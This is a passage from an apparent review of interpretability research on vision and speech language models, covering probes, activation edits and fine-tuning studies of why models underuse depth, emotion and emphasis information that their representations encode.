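To find out whether the models encoded the true depth order, Zou and Marttinen averaged the language model's vectors for the patches covering each object and subtracted one average from the other. They trained a linear probe on scenes in which neither size nor position predicted depth, and it found a direction v along which this difference indicated the closer object:

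z = v · (c_A − c_B)

Here c_A and c_B are the averages for objects A and B, and a positive z means that A is closer. On vertical conflicts, this reading of Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for the model's answers.

The researchers then strengthened the reading. If z was positive, they added a multiple of v to the patches of object A and subtracted it from those of B. If z was negative, they did the reverse. The edit used only the model's own activity and the probe's direction, not the right answer for the scene. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit.

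| Model | Size conflict, rendered | Vertical conflict, rendered | Vertical conflict, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 → 90.8 | 42.8 → 71.4 | 75.0 → 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0 → 83.6 | 7.4 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 61.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.2 → 73.2 | 23.2 → 48.6 | 54.9 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0 → 44.8 | 24.2 → 32.2 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2 → 51.8 | 34.0 → 37.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 |

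The edit barely changed Gemma-4-12B's answers, although a probe could read the depth order from one of its layers in 99 percent of vertical conflicts. The same kind of edit can therefore change the answers of only one of two models, even when the cue is equally easy to read from both.

Simpler remedies worked much less well for Qwen3-VL-8B. Telling the model to ignore size and position lowered its accuracy on vertical conflicts to 36.0 percent, and giving it a predicted depth map raised accuracy only to 51.8 percent.

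The rendered scenes probably exaggerate the problem. Because the researchers set depth and position independently, objects could float above the floor, where vertical position is a poor guide to distance. In photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 75.0 percent of vertical conflicts without the edit. On CV-Bench, an outside test of depth judgements, it scored 95.7 percent without the edit and 93.5 percent with it. The edit helps show how the model works, but it doesn't improve the model's depth judgements in general.

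### Models that do worse than their own encoders

A model can do worse than its encoder at many visual tasks besides judging depth. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested four existing models that combined different image encoders with the same language model. The models' developers had joined the two parts by training only the projector. The researchers compared the complete models' answers with answers they got directly from the encoders. The table gives the results for the encoder DINOv2, as percentages of correct answers.

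| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Find the same point in another photograph of the scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Find the matching part of a similar object | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Find a part with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which picture has the same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
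| Which picture shows a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On several tasks, the complete model did no better with the picture than with a blank one. It also tended to choose the same answer letters with and without the picture, so its answers seem to have come largely from the language model's biases. Three widely used models whose encoders had been trained together with the language model also generally did worse than their encoders.

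Fu and colleagues looked for where the information was lost. They could still read it directly from the projector and most layers of the language model, so it had mostly survived. Adding learned vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped most, and its attention to the points that the question asked about increased.

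That last result suggests that part of the gap arises because the researchers supplied a method for using the encoder's information, while the complete model had to find one itself. To find a matching point, the researchers compared the encoder's vectors at the marked points and chose the most similar pair. The complete model had to find the marks, connect them with their letters and work out that it should compare them.

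Language models can add to the visual information an encoder gives them as well as lose it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about which parts of a picture belong together increased through the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disrupted how encoders combine information from different parts of a picture, and the language models could largely make up for it.

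### Whose knowledge a probe finds

If a trained probe gives the right answer and the model does not, the probe may have learned the answer from its own training rather than from the model's representations. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) compared a probe's predictions with the same model's answers. The task was to predict from the text of an audiobook how strongly the narrator had emphasised each word, on a three-level scale computed from the recording.

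A linear probe of the language model Qwen3.8 27B was right for 66.7 percent of the words. The model's own answers were right for 58.6 percent, or 62.0 percent when the prompt contained 500 example sentences. A lookup table that gave each word its most common label also scored 62.0 percent.

Word identity accounted for most of the probe's success. The same kind of probe scored 62.9 percent on the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context. A more powerful probe reached 66.6 percent using a random vector for each word instead of a language model's representations.

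Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore also compared different occurrences of the same word, where only the context can help. The first-layer probe ranked an emphasised occurrence above an unemphasised one 52 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the model's answers with 500 examples and 69 percent for the best layer's probe. Measured as improvement over the first-layer probe, the answers reflected nearly two-thirds of the contextual information that the best layer's probe found.

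The rest of the gap may come from the definition of emphasis. Two people who read the same text aloud agreed on only 63.8 percent of the labels. The probe learned what the researchers counted as emphasis from about two million labelled words, while the model had to infer it from the prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think this is the most likely explanation, although asking the model for the longest and loudest words instead did not help.

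The gap was larger in the speech model Qwen2-Audio, where a probe scored 74.4 percent and the prompted model scored 39.2 percent. But this gap is harder to interpret because the model often failed to do the task at all. When it could answer freely, it mostly repeated the words without labelling them.

Even a successful probe for pitch is little evidence of what training achieved in the encoder. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed two speech encoders at many points during training. Much of the information about pitch was readable after only 100 training steps, when probes could tell whether a voice was high or low for that speaker with a score of about 0.74 out of 1. That score rose to about 0.85 by the end. The score for identifying speech sounds rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.76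 in one encoder and 0.83 in the other, so training produced most of that information.

Word stress lay in between. It became easier to read during training, but in one encoder the score fell from 0.88 in the eighth layer to 0.64 in the top two. A language model connected only to the top of such an encoder would receive a weaker version of the cue. This result comes from less than five minutes of recordings, and most of the speech models that Peng and Nuchged tested use a different type of encoder.

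Zou and Marttinen's depth probe passed stricter tests. A probe might only learn that cups are usually closer than sofas, so *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) removes the image to check whether a readable spatial signal comes from it. Zou and Marttinen similarly replaced photographs of vertical conflicts with a grey image, and the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6 to 40.3 percent. With the original photographs, the probe did as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones. Its readings therefore depended on the picture, although the probe had learned from labelled scenes which direction to read.

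### What a successful edit shows

As with activation patching, a successful edit shows that the later layers respond to the edited state, but not that the model already had the right information about the input. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* describes edits that make a model treat a red flower as blue, and their success is not evidence that the model represented the flower as blue before the edit.

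Similarly, the projector of the speech model Phi-4 had lost most of the information about emotion in one set of recordings. Yet adding the difference between angry and neutral voices raised the share of angry recordings that the model labelled "angry" from 45 to 100 percent. The researchers supplied this direction and the later layers responded to it, so the edit would have worked even if the model had detected no emotion in the individual recordings.

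Zou and Marttinen's edit is better evidence of an unused capacity because its direction depends on what the model encodes about each picture, so it can correct opposite mistakes. Edits in random directions had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, and reversing the edit reversed the change in the model's answers. The model evidently encoded depth correctly, and its later layers could respond to that information.

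Zou and Marttinen still supplied the connection between the two. They read the sign of z with a trained probe and wrote a much stronger signal back into the model. In the rendered scenes, the vector they added to each patch was as long as the average vector in that layer. Peng and Nuchged's edit with α = 1 was 8 to 19 percent as long as the vector it changed, in the two models where they measured this. A signal as strong as Zou and Marttinen's may never occur when the model processes an ordinary picture. Even with this help, the model answered correctly in only 71.4 percent of vertical conflicts, although the probe read the sign correctly in 99.0 percent.

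The unedited model's preference between the two objects tended to follow the depth reading in photographs but hardly did in rendered scenes. Zou and Marttinen's results fit a model that uses depth to some extent in familiar pictures and gives it too little weight in unusual ones. But the photographs contain other cues to depth, which could influence both the depth reading and the answer.

A gentler intervention highlights relevant evidence instead of giving the model a direction. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the regions of a picture that contained such evidence, then highlighted them. This improved accuracy in several families of models without further training. Highlighting shows the model where to look without pushing it towards a particular answer, so it is less likely to create the ability it is meant to reveal.

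### Whether training caused the underuse

Training data may plausibly make a model neglect tone or depth, but the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from comparing models with different training. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) played speech models the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have almost the same encoder, but Qwen2-Audio had learned to answer in text, while Qwen2.5-Omni had also learned to produce speech.

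| Measure (percent correct) | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer | 82 | 85 |
| Probe, last layer of the language model | 79 | 74 |
| Model's own description, all styles | 20 | 54 |
| Model's own description, whispered speech | 1 | 94 |

Speaking style was slightly easier to read from the last layer of Qwen2-Audio than from that of Qwen2.5-Omni, but it influenced Qwen2.5-Omni's answers far more. Koduru and colleagues attribute this influence to Qwen2.5-Omni having learned to produce speech, which requires a model to keep track of how things sound, but the two models also have different projectors and language models. A third model, Chroma, had learned to imitate voices, but its descriptions still depended mainly on the words. Koduru and colleagues suggest that its training preserved style for producing speech but not for predicting text. Strict scoring explains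 some of the remaining errors, such as when Qwen2.5-Omni described sad speech as "sleepy".

In Peng and Nuchged's results, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5 recovered the most on the second emotion set, which was new to all four models. These two are known to have been trained on standard collections of emotional speech. They had no such advantage in telling questions from statements. We would expect this if training on emotional speech had taught them to use emotional cues in speech, but the models also differ in other ways.

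In Zou and Marttinen's photographs, vertical position was a more reliable cue to depth than size. The lower of two objects was closer in 76.3 percent of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger was closer in only 58.1 percent of pairs with a clear difference in size. Vertical position also misled eight of the eleven models more than size did. However, these photographs are not the models' training data, and Zou and Marttinen note that the match does not establish a cause.

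Further training can remove at least some of the underuse. *DepthLM* reports that vision-language models can estimate distances as accurately as specialised networks after fine-tuning on text answers, with no change to their architecture or loss. The method also required marking the point in question on the picture and adjusting for differences between cameras. Together with Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning results, this shows that such models can learn to use depth. It does not show why they had not learned it before, because good fine-tuning could also overcome a problem that the original training data did not cause. Not all further training works. SpaceThinker, a model fine-tuned on artificial examples of spatial reasoning, was still right in only 32.4 percent of vertical conflicts.

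A direct test would resemble the pitch experiments, in which researchers trained the same architectures on different sounds. Researchers could train two copies of the same encoder and language model to name a speaker's emotion, one on recordings in which the words always reveal the emotion and the other on recordings in which only the voice does. None of these studies has made that comparison. If only the second copy then followed the voice when voice and words disagreed, the difference in training data would be the cause. If neither did, the more likely causes would be the design or what the language model had already learned from text.
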